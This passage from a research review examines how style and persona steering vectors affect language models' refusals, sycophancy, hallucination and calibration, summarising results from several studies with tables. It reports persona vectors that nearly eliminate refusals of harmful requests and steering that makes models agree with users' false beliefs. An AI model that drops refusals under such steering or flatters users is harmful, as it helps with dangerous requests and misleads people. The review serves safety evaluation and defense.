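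When the researchers raised the steering strength to 4, the DeepSeek model complied with 60.0% of requests under the conscientious and agreeable persona, the highest rate among the ten personas. In a smaller check at a strength of 1, the compliance rate was 51.2% under that persona and 33.8% under the careless one.

The neutral persona's rate was 28.8% in the steered test on the DeepSeek model, which the researchers attribute to the high steering strength. But a neutral persona has no high or low traits, so their method adds nothing to the activations. If 28.8% is this model's rate without a persona, most of the other vectors made it safer, since the steered personas averaged 21.7%.

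QwQ showed almost no effect, at 9.3% overall and 9.4% for the neutral persona. In its written reasoning, it mentioned rules and corrected itself more often than the DeepSeek model did. The researchers counted these mentions and corrections with simple word patterns, and they treat the link to safety as a hypothesis. The vectors may also have been too weak to affect QwQ.

### Smaller effects from ten single traits

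A second study of Big Five vectors found much milder effects. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct toward ten traits, one at a time, at a single layer. They tested each on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The model complied with 25.3% of them without steering:

| Trait | Harmful compliance | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Inventive | 29.8% | +4.5 |
| Careless | 29.1% | +3.8 |
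| Outgoing | 26.5% | +1.2 |
| Self-interested | 25.9% | +0.6 |
| Calm | 25.0% | −0.3 |
| Dependable | 24.9% | −0.4 |
| Compassionate | 24.1% | −1.2 |
| Solitary | 24.0% | −1.3 |
| Nervous | 21.1% | −4.2 |
| Consistent | 20.5% | −4.8 |

The unsteered rate is surprisingly high. Li and Kasneci measured 2.4% on plain requests with the same model, so the two studies' requests or judges must differ a lot. The changes are also small enough that chance could explain several of them.

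Openness (here "inventive") was the most harmful single trait in both studies, and nervousness was among the safest. But dependability and compassion did harm on Llama and not on Qwen2.5-7B, while carelessness did harm only on Qwen2.5-7B, so a deployer can't reuse one model's list of safe traits for another.

Feng and colleagues argue that safety training protects a model by making harmful traits hard to induce. Self-interest fits this claim, because steering raised it by only 4.9 points out of 100 and barely changed compliance. But how easily steering induces a trait doesn't predict whether the trait does harm. Steering raised nervousness by 32.6 points and made the model refuse more often, while raising inventiveness by 25.1 points made it refuse less.

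They advise developers to test composite vectors for safety before deployment, exclude or limit traits known to weaken refusals, and filter the output. The advice is sensible, but they didn't test any composite for safety themselves.

They did test whether the personality effects add, and found them nearly additive. On a carelessness scale from 0 to 100, the model scored 2.8 without steering, 3.5 with the inventive vector and 10.5 with the nervous one. Adding both increases to the unsteered score predicts 11.2, the same score they measured with both vectors together.

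We can't assume that safety effects add too. If effects on refusals added, the inventive and nervous vectors (+4.5 and −4.2) would nearly cancel, but nobody has checked whether they do. The Qwen3.5-9B combinations show that such a sum can be very wrong.

### Combining a compliant persona with a refusal vector

Zhong and Li ran a different kind of combination, in which one vector weakens refusals and another is supposed to restore them.

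They built their compliant persona by contrasting instructions to act as an "unrestricted expert" with instructions to withhold information and refuse, so it is no surprise that the resulting vector suppresses refusals. More surprisingly, its cosine with the refusal direction was only −0.18 on Llama-3.1-8B and −0.28 on Qwen2.5-7B, so a vector can nearly eliminate refusals with only a modest negative cosine.

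On 313 harmful requests, the vector cut Llama's refusal rate from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42.2% of the steered answers were harmful. Another 56.2% were neither refusals nor harmful, and were typically incoherent or off topic. On 50 harmless questions, every answer was coherent and none was a refusal, so testing only on such questions would not have revealed the problem.

Adding a refusal vector helped only when it entered late enough. These are the results on Llama, where the persona vector entered at layer 20:

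| Vectors added | Refused | Harmful | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Persona | 1.6% | 42.2% | 56.2% |
| Persona, and refusal at layer 14 | 2.6% | 95.8% | 1.6% |
| Persona, and refusal at layer 22 | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |
| Persona, and refusal at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% | 24.6% | 9.9% |

The 95.8% probably results from an error by one of the judges. Llama Guard classified 98.1% of those answers as unsafe, but GPT-4o gave them an average score of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3 for how much harmful detail they contained.

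Li, Yang and colleagues used the same version of Llama Guard for their results on the same model. They checked it against two other classifiers on 1,500 answers, and it matched the majority 90.5% of the time. But they found that it sometimes flagged incoherent text from strongly steered personas as unsafe, so some of the high rates for combinations on Llama may overstate how much usable help the model gave.

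Zhong and Li conclude that the persona acts late in the model, affecting whether the model expresses a refusal rather than whether it forms one. Their main evidence is that removing the persona direction from the activations at layer 20 brought the refusal rate back to 96.8%. But they had added the vector at that same layer, so removing it mostly undid the steering.

Removal at later layers is more informative, restoring 85.9% of refusals at layer 22 but only 49.8% at layer 24. Removing a random direction at layer 22 restored none. The damage evidently became harder to undo within a few layers. Because the persona vector was always added at layer 20, the experiment can't show whether adding it earlier would have a different effect.

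### Moving away from the default assistant

Any persona might weaken refusals simply by making a model less like the assistant its developers trained it to be. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures this. They had three models play 275 characters, from lawyers to ghosts, and computed

a = mean(h as the default assistant) − mean(h in character)

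The researchers used Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Unlike Li, Yang and colleagues, they set steering strength in proportion to the typical length of each model's activations.

The test of the axis used 1,100 prompts that told the model to adopt a persona likely to help with a harmful request. These prompts produced harmful answers in 65.3 to 88.5% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same kind of question without a persona. Steering toward the assistant cut harmful answers substantially. The steered models usually redirected the answer toward something harmless, and refusals rose only slightly in some of them.

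Steering away from the assistant raised harmful compliance only slightly. The compliance rates before steering left limited room for an increase, so this result doesn't show how the same steering would affect plain requests.

In another test, the researchers asked a model to play a role and then asked it a harmful question. The further the role moved the model from the assistant persona, the more often it gave harmful answers, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The content of the role also mattered, since the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though both were about equally far from the assistant persona.

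Lu and colleagues also propose a safeguard called activation capping, which sets a minimum for the assistant component:

h′ = h − a · min(a · h − τ, 0)

The vector a is rescaled to length one, so a · h is how far the activation h points toward the assistant, and τ is the minimum allowed value of a · h. If τ is 5 and a · h is 3, the formula adds 2a. If a · h is 6, it changes nothing. Applying the formula at 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of general ability.

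Capping activations along the assistant axis might not stop a harmful steering vector. Zhong and Li's compliant persona vector stopped nearly all refusals on Llama, yet its cosine with the assistant axis was only 0.10 to 0.13. Because that cosine is positive, the vector pushes a model slightly toward the default assistant, which would not trigger the cap.

### Whether prompted personas are the greater risk

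One could argue that the attention to vectors is misplaced, because prompted personas do more harm. On Gemma and both Qwen3.5 models, harmful compliance averaged 25 to 32% under persona prompts and 3.5 to 11% under steering. The persona prompts that Lu and colleagues tested worked most of the time. Any user can try such a prompt, while adding a vector requires access to the model's activations.

As a claim about attacks by users, this is right. It is less convincing for a developer choosing how to give a chatbot a friendly personality. The high averages for prompting come largely from personas such as narcissism and carelessness, which few companies would want. For the conscientious and agreeable persona, the comparison looks different:

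| Model | Neutral prompt | Persona prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 3.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 12.3% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 7.5% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 6.8% | 1.5% |

Prompting raised harmful compliance by less than 5 points on all four models. Steering raised it much more on two of them, but on the other two the steering may hardly have worked.

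Combining prompted traits can also give worse results than prompting for each alone. On Gemma, separate prompts for conscientiousness, agreeableness and calm gave 19.3%, 7.0% and 14.5%, but the persona that combined all three, "Calm Authority", gave 47.8%. The wording of that prompt, rather than the traits, may explain the increase.

The risk of a persona is more predictable across models when it is prompted than when it is steered with vectors. Prompted personas ranked in a similar order of risk on all four models, with rank correlations from 0.71 to 0.96, so a prompt that is dangerous on one model is probably dangerous on others. However, a persona that is safe as a prompt may be unsafe as a vector, even on the same model.

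## Effects on honesty: sycophancy and false statements

Most conversations contain no harmful request, so refusals do nothing to protect the user in them. Honesty does, and a style vector could weaken it in several ways. Suppose someone asks how to clean a bathroom with bleach:

- The model states a falsehood, for example that bleach works better with vinegar. (Mixing them releases toxic chlorine gas.)
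- The user suggests adding vinegar, and the model agrees, which is a form of sycophancy.
- The model explains correctly how to use bleach but leaves out the warning against mixing it with acids.

Most tests simply count wrong answers, so they can't separate a lie from a mistake.

Steering toward a warm style seems most likely to make a model agree with the user. Warm replies often validate what the user says, so the average difference between warm and neutral replies may include validation as well as tone. The opening words could matter too, because a reply that starts with "That makes sense" will probably go on to agree, just as one that starts with "Sure, here is" usually goes on to help.

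A terse style is more likely to make the model omit caveats, because warnings take up words. It could also lead to false statements if the model answers without working through the problem first, although bluntness might make the model quicker to correct people. An agreeable expert persona could lead to omitted caveats, false statements and sycophancy, since a model playing that role has to please the user and always have an answer.

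### Warmth and agreement with users

The strongest evidence that warmth harms honesty comes from fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights, so it is only indirect evidence about steering. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on real conversations with the replies rewritten to be warmer. They then asked the models questions with checkable answers, sometimes adding a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

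When users stated false beliefs, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of the original models. When users also expressed emotions, the gap was 12 points. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before, so testing only refusals would not have revealed the additional errors.

After two of the models were trained to be cold and concise, their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the warm models' additional errors. Asking for warmth in a system prompt also increased errors, but less consistently.

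A steering vector may not reproduce any of this. The nearest test is by Ogasawara and colleagues, who steered Llama-2-7B-Chat with vectors for warmth and sycophancy. The table shows how often the model preferred the answer that displayed each trait, out of two choices:

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Toward warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Away from sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
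| Both, by plain addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, with the vectors separated | 51.5% | 42.0% |
| Both, separated and set to fixed values | 51.5% | 43.0% |

The warmth vector alone did not make the model more sycophantic. This is limited evidence that warmth doesn't increase sycophancy, because the vector raised warmth by only 4.5 points and sycophancy was already so high that it had little room to rise.

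Ogasawara and colleagues also took unusual care to isolate warmth when they built the vector. They had other models write replies to 1,000 prompts at five levels of warmth, while keeping the facts, the degree of agreement and the expressed certainty the same. In 503 cases the correct reply had to contradict the user, and an AI reviewer found that none of the replies endorsed the user's belief at any level of warmth. Simply contrasting prompts with and without "Be warm" does nothing to keep agreement out of the vector.

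The effect in the other direction was large. Steering away from sycophancy cut the warmth score by 35 points, so a company that adds such a vector to keep a friendly chatbot honest could make it much less friendly.

Separating the two vectors partly solved that problem. It kept 12 to 13 points more warmth than plain addition but did not lower sycophancy any further, and warmth stayed well below its unsteered level. The researchers say the two vectors point in similar directions, and their plots show the examples for both traits spread along a shared diagonal. However, the researchers give no cosine similarity for this pair.

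The two vectors may also interact slightly in their effect on sycophancy. If their effects added, using both would give a score of 85.0 − 0.5 − 39.0 = 45.5%. The actual score was 51.5%, so the warmth vector may have weakened the correction for sycophancy even though it had almost no effect alone. The scores move in half-point steps, which suggests about 200 questions, so the six-point gap is only about 12 answers and could be chance. If the gap is real, overlap between the vectors doesn't explain it, because separating them left the score unchanged.

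A score near 50% is also ambiguous, because it could come from a model that judges each question independently or from one that guesses because of steering.

### Persona vectors that reduce sycophancy

Some persona vectors make a model agree with users less, even though they weren't built to do so. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) used ready-made vectors from the library of characters behind the assistant axis to steer Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B toward three critical roles: a skeptic, a judge and a devil's advocate. For comparison, they built a sycophancy vector from about 2,000 pairs of answers and steered the models away from it.

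Each test used 150 questions, in which a user states a philosophical opinion and the model chooses between two answers. The main measure was

s = log P(the answer that matches the user's opinion) − log P(the other answer)

A positive s means the model leans toward agreeing. On average, the three role vectors lowered s 68% as much as the purpose-built vector did on Gemma, and 98% as much on Qwen. On Gemma, the skeptic vector cut the share of sycophantic answers by 9.6 percentage points, slightly more than the purpose-built vector's 8.9.

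Almost any vector would have produced part of this effect. On Qwen, random vectors of the same strength lowered s by 0.76 on average, roughly a third to a half of the drop the critical roles produced. Random vectors had much less effect on Gemma, so the evidence that the roles themselves matter is stronger there.

Kelkar and colleagues also tuned each vector's strength on a separate set of sycophancy questions to make its effect stand out. A company would instead choose the strength that gives the right style, and that strength could change sycophancy less.

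Cosine similarity predicted these effects poorly. The cosines between the role vectors and the purpose-built vector, which points toward sycophancy, all had absolute values below 0.17. On Gemma, the critical role vectors reduced sycophancy, but their cosines were zero or slightly positive, which would have led a developer to expect no change or a slight increase.

A role's name also did not reliably predict how steering toward it would affect sycophancy. Steering toward the scientist and contrarian roles reduced sycophancy in Gemma, but Qwen became less sycophantic when steered away from them.

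The results for agreeable roles matter more to a company that wants a pleasant chatbot. On Gemma, vectors for a peacekeeper, a pacifist and a collaborator raised s by only 0.03 on average, and the increases were inconsistent. The test on Qwen was less informative because the unsteered model's sycophancy rate was already 84%, the pacifist vector made the model repeat itself, and tuning resulted in steering away from the other two roles.

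These questions are about opinions, so agreeing with the user isn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers also gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. With either the skeptic or the judge vector, it gave the correct fact all 16 times, as it did without steering. So these vectors didn't make it contradict everything, but the test couldn't show whether they correct mistakes, because the unsteered model made none.

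### Agreeable characters and the default assistant

Results from prompted personas also suggest that an agreeable character is not necessarily less honest. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, gave 13 small open-weight models 275 personas each. They measured each persona's agreeableness with a personality questionnaire, then had users state 4,950 opinions and ask for agreement.

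In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas were more sycophantic. But in the same nine models, the average persona was less sycophantic than the model with no persona at all. These six models show the range of results. A score of 0 means the model always disagreed, and 1 means it always agreed:

| Model | Correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy | Sycophancy, no persona | Sycophancy, average persona |
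|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.87 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-3-1B | −0.20 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.48 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

The averages include confrontational characters that no company would deploy, which could explain the drop, though on Llama they don't seem to explain all of it. If Llama's score changes linearly with a persona's agreeableness, the reported averages and spreads imply a score of about 0.24 for the most agreeable persona possible, still below the 0.36 for no persona.

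Sycophancy may drop because the default assistant already tends to agree with users, so any move away from it reduces agreement. If so, a persona could make a model less sycophantic while also weakening its refusals. The scoring may also explain part of the drop, because Shah and colleagues classified the replies by keywords and patterns, which could miss agreement that a character expresses in unusual words.

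These results come from prompts, not steering vectors. On Llama, the conscientious and agreeable persona was safe as a prompt but not as a vector, so an agreeable persona that lowers sycophancy when prompted could still raise it when applied as a vector.

### Honesty as a side effect of other steering

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino et al., 2026) reports the broadest measurements of side effects, from tests of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 18 datasets. It steers the models toward one goal at a time: removing refusals, reducing one of two kinds of hallucination, or reducing one of two kinds of social bias. None of these goals is a style, but the benchmark covers many behaviors that a style vector might disturb.

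They compared five steering methods. Two remove a difference-of-means direction from the activations or reset it to a typical value. One adds a difference of means, and the other two add the main direction in which contrasting examples vary. For each method, the researchers summarized the side effects in one number:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

The average covers every dataset outside the steering goal. If the scores on three datasets don't change and the score on a fourth falls by 20 points, the entanglement is √(400 / 4) = 10 points. It would also be 10 if the fourth score rose by 20 points, so entanglement measures how much a model changed but not whether it got worse.

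#### Sycophancy

Removing refusals also made the models significantly more sycophantic and more inclined to prolong conversations. Siu and colleagues group these two behaviors with favoring particular brands and claiming human traits, and report that scores in this group fell by up to 76%. That figure is the worst case across the four behaviors, so it may not reflect the typical effect on sycophancy.

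This result is relevant to style vectors because some of these vectors also weaken refusals. If refusing a request and disagreeing with a user rely on some of the same internal features, one vector could damage both. However, two of the five methods remove or reset the refusal direction, which is much more drastic than adding a style vector that partly opposes it. Sycophancy can also increase without a loss of refusals, as it did in the warm models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained.

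#### Hallucination

Siu and colleagues measured intrinsic hallucination, in which an answer contradicts the text the model was given, and extrinsic hallucination, in which the model makes claims that neither that text nor its training data support.

Even steering aimed at reducing hallucination often failed to do so. On extrinsic hallucination, it had almost no effect for Gemma and Qwen, but two methods improved Llama's accuracy by roughly 50% over its baseline. One of those methods also reduced intrinsic hallucination, while the other increased it.

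The results for social bias are more relevant to the concern about style vectors, because they show that a vector can affect whether a model's statements are true even when it barely achieves its intended effect. Steering against bias achieved less than 20% of the possible improvement, but it changed hallucination rates unpredictably on Gemma and Qwen.

Steering a model toward honesty can also weaken its refusals. Llama steered to reduce intrinsic hallucination answered some harmful requests, even when the researchers applied the vector only to prompts that met a condition.

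All these side effects depended heavily on steering strength. By default, the researchers rejected any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed amount. Without this filter, side effects often more than doubled when they steered refusals or hallucination. A developer who strengthens a style vector until the style is obvious may not be applying any such limit.

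### Why a knowledge test can miss false statements

Researchers often check a steered model with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A good score shows that the model can still pick correct answers, but the test doesn't measure whether the answers it writes itself are true.

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B toward six traits, including humor and passion. Another model rated the coherence of the answers from 0 to 100, with lower scores for confusion, lack of clarity and hallucination. MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% with every vector except the one for hallucination, even at steering strengths where the coherence rating had collapsed.

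The coherence rating shows that a stable MMLU score is a poor guide to a steered model's written answers. Ibrahim and colleagues found something similar with fine-tuned models. Four of the five they trained to be warmer kept their MMLU scores, but all five made more errors on other factual questions. The coherence rating doesn't show how many false statements the humor and passion vectors caused, because it combines invented facts with garbled text.

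### Short answers and missing caveats

Indirect evidence suggests that terse styles do little harm to accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that each extra 100 characters in an answer was associated with only 0.32 points fewer errors, and the models they trained to be cold and concise did about as well as the originals or better. However, these findings may not apply to brevity vectors, because training a model to be concise may teach it which details to keep, while a vector pushes it toward shorter text whatever the question.

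Missing caveats have received even less attention. In one example from Ogasawara and colleagues, a user who was feeling down wanted to eat ice cream. The unsteered model agreed but warned against overdoing it, and adding the sycophancy vector removed the warning. The steered answer contained no false claim, so a test of factual accuracy would not have detected the change.

Common test designs also make caveats hard to measure. A model answering a multiple-choice question has no chance to add one. Siu and colleagues let their models write only 64 tokens, or about 50 words, so a warning at the end of a longer answer would have been cut off. Li and Kasneci tested a conciseness vector, which directly shortens answers, but they measured its effect on refusals and not on warnings.

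### Honesty with several style vectors at once

None of these studies measured how often a model agrees with false beliefs or leaves out needed caveats when two or more style vectors are applied. Ogasawara and colleagues' experiment comes closest for sycophancy, but it combined one style vector with a vector meant to make the model more honest. A company that combines warmth with brevity would have no honesty vector to counteract their effects.

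The closest evidence on false statements is Ghasemi and colleagues' TruthfulQA result. It is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show what the model would do if a user insisted on a misconception.

Testing warmth and brevity vectors separately may miss sycophancy that appears only when they are combined. A warm model might normally soften a correction with sympathy, and a brief one might state it bluntly. Steering toward both favors a short, kind answer, which could leave out the correction even if neither vector alone would have that effect. Testing this would require asking the same questions, with and without a false belief stated by the user, under no vector, each vector alone and both together.

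## Effects on calibration

Users rely on a model's confidence to decide which answers to check. If a style vector makes a model sound more confident without making it more accurate, users will check too few of its answers. Unlike sycophancy, this can happen even when the user has expressed no opinion.

No published study appears to have measured how tone, length or persona vectors, alone or in combination, affect calibration. Researchers have used steering to change a model's confidence a great deal, but with vectors built for that purpose.

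### Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error, a researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, then compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) uses 25 bins of equal width.

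Suppose a model states 90% confidence in 100 answers and gets 70 right, then states 60% confidence in another 100 and gets 55 right. The gaps are 20 and 5 points. Because the two groups are the same size, the calibration error is the average of the gaps, 12.5 points.

Suppose a vector for a confident tone moves the model's stated confidence to 95% on all 200 answers without changing its accuracy. All the answers then fall into one bin, where 125 (62.5%) are right. The calibration error rises to 32.5 points, but an accuracy test would show no change.

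A low calibration error doesn't guarantee that a model's stated confidence is useful. Suppose a model is right on 70% of one group of questions and 55% of another group of the same size. If a cautious tone made it state 62.5% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but users could no longer tell which answers to check. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), partly corrects for this. It would be 0.234 if the model always stated 62.5%, and a slightly better 0.229 if it stated 70% for the first group and 55% for the second.

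### Confidence in probabilities and in words

A model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to its answer's tokens or the certainty it expresses in its text, either as a number, such as "90%", or as a hedge, such as "maybe."

A model's token probabilities and its stated confidence can differ widely in calibration. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on competition math problems and found a calibration error of 68.4 points using token probabilities and 14.9 using stated confidence.

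A style vector could disturb the calibration of the confidence a model expresses in words without affecting the calibration of its probabilities, or the reverse. A brevity vector, for example, might delete "maybe" from an answer without changing the probabilities behind it. Most chatbot users see only the words, so they rely on such hedges to judge the model's confidence. A company that sends low-probability answers to a human reviewer also needs the probabilities to stay reliable.

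### Steering confidence directly

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to decline. The confidence vector was the difference in mean activations between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence answers. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector could not simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

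On 500 other questions, the model declined to answer 66.5% under the strongest steering toward low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering toward high confidence. From the first setting to the second, accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, but the share of all questions it got wrong rose from about 14% to 43% because it answered far more of them.

The researchers attribute about two thirds of the effect to changes in the model's confidence, and about a quarter to a change in how confident it had to be before it answered. A style vector could in principle make a model answer too readily by changing either one. These figures don't show how calibration changed, because a model can answer more often and still report its confidence accurately.

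#### A separate strength for each question

Miao and Ungar used a steering vector to change models' stated confidence. The vector is the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence replies to the same questions. On math problems, applying it at a strength of −0.75 lowered Mistral-7B's average stated confidence from 64.7% to 23.1%, while a strength of 0.75 raised it to 99.0%.

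A fixed strength pushes every question the same way, which can't fix a model that is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. So they chose the strength separately for each question:

1. A linear formula reads the model's activations before it answers and predicts how likely it is to be right.
2. A curve fitted on other questions converts that prediction into the strength that should produce the same stated confidence.

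This cut the calibration error, in percentage points, on all three models:

| Model | Without steering | With steering | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 4.0-fold |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 10.6-fold |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 3.4-fold |

Miao and Ungar describe the improvement as four- to sevenfold, which doesn't match these figures. They also averaged the stated confidence over 50 attempts at each question, so a user who sees only one attempt would get a less reliable confidence estimate.

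The models rated their confidence and solved the problems in separate runs. When they did both in the same response, steering their confidence also made them less accurate. A style vector usually stays on for the whole answer, so it could both raise confidence and lower accuracy.

#### The best strength is in the middle

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, asked two small models to answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They traced the inflated ratings to a small set of components in each model and subtracted an overconfidence vector from the outputs of the top ten. This is narrower than ordinary steering, which changes the whole residual stream. On one set of questions, PopQA, the calibration error in percentage points was:

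| Model | No steering | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.2 | 24.5 | 16.6 | 11.1 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.0 | 33.8 | 19.6 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 3.1 |

Calibration was best at a steering strength of 0.5 or 0.6 and worse at higher strengths, though still much better than without steering. The best strength fell in this range for four of the six combinations of model and question set.

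Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger steering may disrupt other signals the model uses to estimate its confidence. Qwen may simply have started giving every answer about the same confidence. At a steering strength of 0.8, its calibration error and Brier score are both 0.170, which is what a model would score if it gave every answer a confidence of zero and got 17% of them right.

The Llama results also show the risk of relying on calibration error alone. The error was lowest at 0.6, but the Brier score was better at 0.5 (0.146 versus 0.161), so the ratings at 0.5 were more informative about which answers were right.

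If a style vector also affects confidence, the strength that gives the right style would suit calibration only by luck.

### How a style vector could change confidence

All three studies steered confidence on purpose. They show that a vector can make calibration much better or worse, so a style vector that overlaps with a confidence direction could disturb it. But the studies don't show that ordinary style vectors have this overlap.

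One reason to expect some overlap is that sounding sure is partly a matter of style. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed the difference in a model's mean activations between questions it answered with doubt and questions it answered flatly. Adding this direction made three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less.

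The models' hedges only roughly matched their uncertainty. Ji and colleagues measured uncertainty by sampling several answers to each question and checking how much the answers varied in meaning. On Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between this measure and expressed doubt ranged from 0.59 on one set of questions to 0.05 on another.

To get an authoritative tone, a developer would probably contrast assertive text with hesitant text, and might recover much the same direction with its sign reversed. A brevity vector could also overlap with that direction.

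Studies of prompted personas provide indirect evidence that style vectors can affect calibration. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports that models stated higher confidence when told to be an expert and lower confidence when told to be a novice, with little change in accuracy. *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026) found that the effects of prompted personalities on over- and underconfidence varied between models. Vectors for the same personas might have different effects than prompts.

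A vector built for another purpose can also make a model express unwarranted doubt. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) describes adding an ambiguity vector to a model and asking it when the current Dalai Lama was born. The model called the question "slightly ambiguous" because several people have held the title, although only one holds it now.

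The effects of combined vectors are especially hard to predict because calibration error doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time but always states 60% confidence, an error of 10 points. A tone vector and a brevity vector each raise its stated confidence by 15 points. Either one alone brings it to 75% and reduces the error to 5 points. Together, their effects on confidence add, bringing stated confidence to 90% and increasing the error to 20 points.

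### The closest measurements of style

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, come closest to measuring how a style vector affects expressed confidence. They steered three models toward about 50 behaviors each, one at a time, and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviors, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. One of the 67 was uncertainty disclosure, meaning that the answer includes the model's level of confidence or the limits of its knowledge.

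On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness increased uncertainty disclosure. This result comes from one line fitted through both positive and negative strengths, so it also suggests that steering toward less thorough answers would reduce disclosure, which is a reason for caution with terse styles. But more disclosure doesn't necessarily mean better calibration, because a model could express doubt about answers it gets right.

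Steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward uncertainty disclosure made it less thorough. Cosine similarity can't predict both effects, because it is the same whichever vector comes first. Across the study, the best of several versions of cosine similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects.

Ong and colleagues also found that cosine similarity with the refusal direction did not predict changes in refusals, whereas Li and colleagues had found a close fit. The results may differ because Ong and colleagues tested borderline and harmless requests instead of openly harmful or adversarial prompts. Still, low cosine similarity between a style vector and a confidence direction would be weak evidence that the vector does not affect the model's confidence.

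Studies of style often leave out confidence. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) prompted eight models for 13 styles, such as "friendly" and "expert", and had a judge compare the answers with neutral ones. For 59% of the pairs of styles, asking for one moved the judge's preference on the other at least 10 points away from an even split. Confidence was not one of the 13 styles. The study also excluded "concise", "detailed" and "short" because it held answer length constant.

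### The missing measurement

The first thing to measure is how much style vectors overlap with a confidence direction. A researcher could build this direction by subtracting the mean activation for low stated confidence from the mean for high stated confidence, then compute how far a combination of style vectors shifts activations along it in total, as for the refusal direction. The same calculation with Ji and colleagues' doubt direction would measure the overlap with hedging. Neither calculation requires generating steered text.

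Ong and colleagues predict side effects with a more elaborate method that accounts for how later layers change a vector. Using only unsteered text, they fit one linear formula that predicts how a change at the steered layer will appear several layers later, and another that recognizes a given behavior there. For the side effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the direction right 68 to 78% of the time. Its advantage over cosine similarity in predicting direction was small enough to be due to chance, so it isn't a substitute for steering the model and measuring the result.

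The second measurement is calibration error on the same factual questions, with no vector, with each style vector alone, and with all of them together. A random vector of the same length as the combined vector would serve as a control. The vectors should stay on while the model answers and rates its confidence, as they would in a deployed chatbot. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) already applies four style vectors at once and covers 36 style preferences, so a similar experiment could also ask the model to rate its confidence.

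For each answer, the researcher would record whether it was right, its token probability, its stated confidence and any hedges. The researcher should report average confidence minus accuracy alongside the calibration error, to show whether the model became too confident or too cautious. A brevity vector may also make the model omit its stated confidence. If so, the researcher should compare only the questions for which the model stated its confidence under every condition, and should report the share of missing ratings separately.

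Records of stated confidence, accuracy and token probabilities would help explain any damage to calibration. If stated confidence rises while accuracy and token probabilities stay the same, the vector has mainly changed how the model expresses its confidence. If accuracy falls while stated confidence stays the same, the vector is probably interfering with how the model works out its answers, and adding hedges back would not fix that.

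## Ways to remove the side effects from a vector

A developer who finds that a style vector weakens refusals can correct the vector, rebuild it from safer examples, or switch it off for some requests. Most experiments on these remedies corrected one vector at a time and measured its effect on refusals, so they give little evidence about how the remedies affect honesty or calibration, or how well they work when vectors are combined.

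### Subtracting the refusal direction

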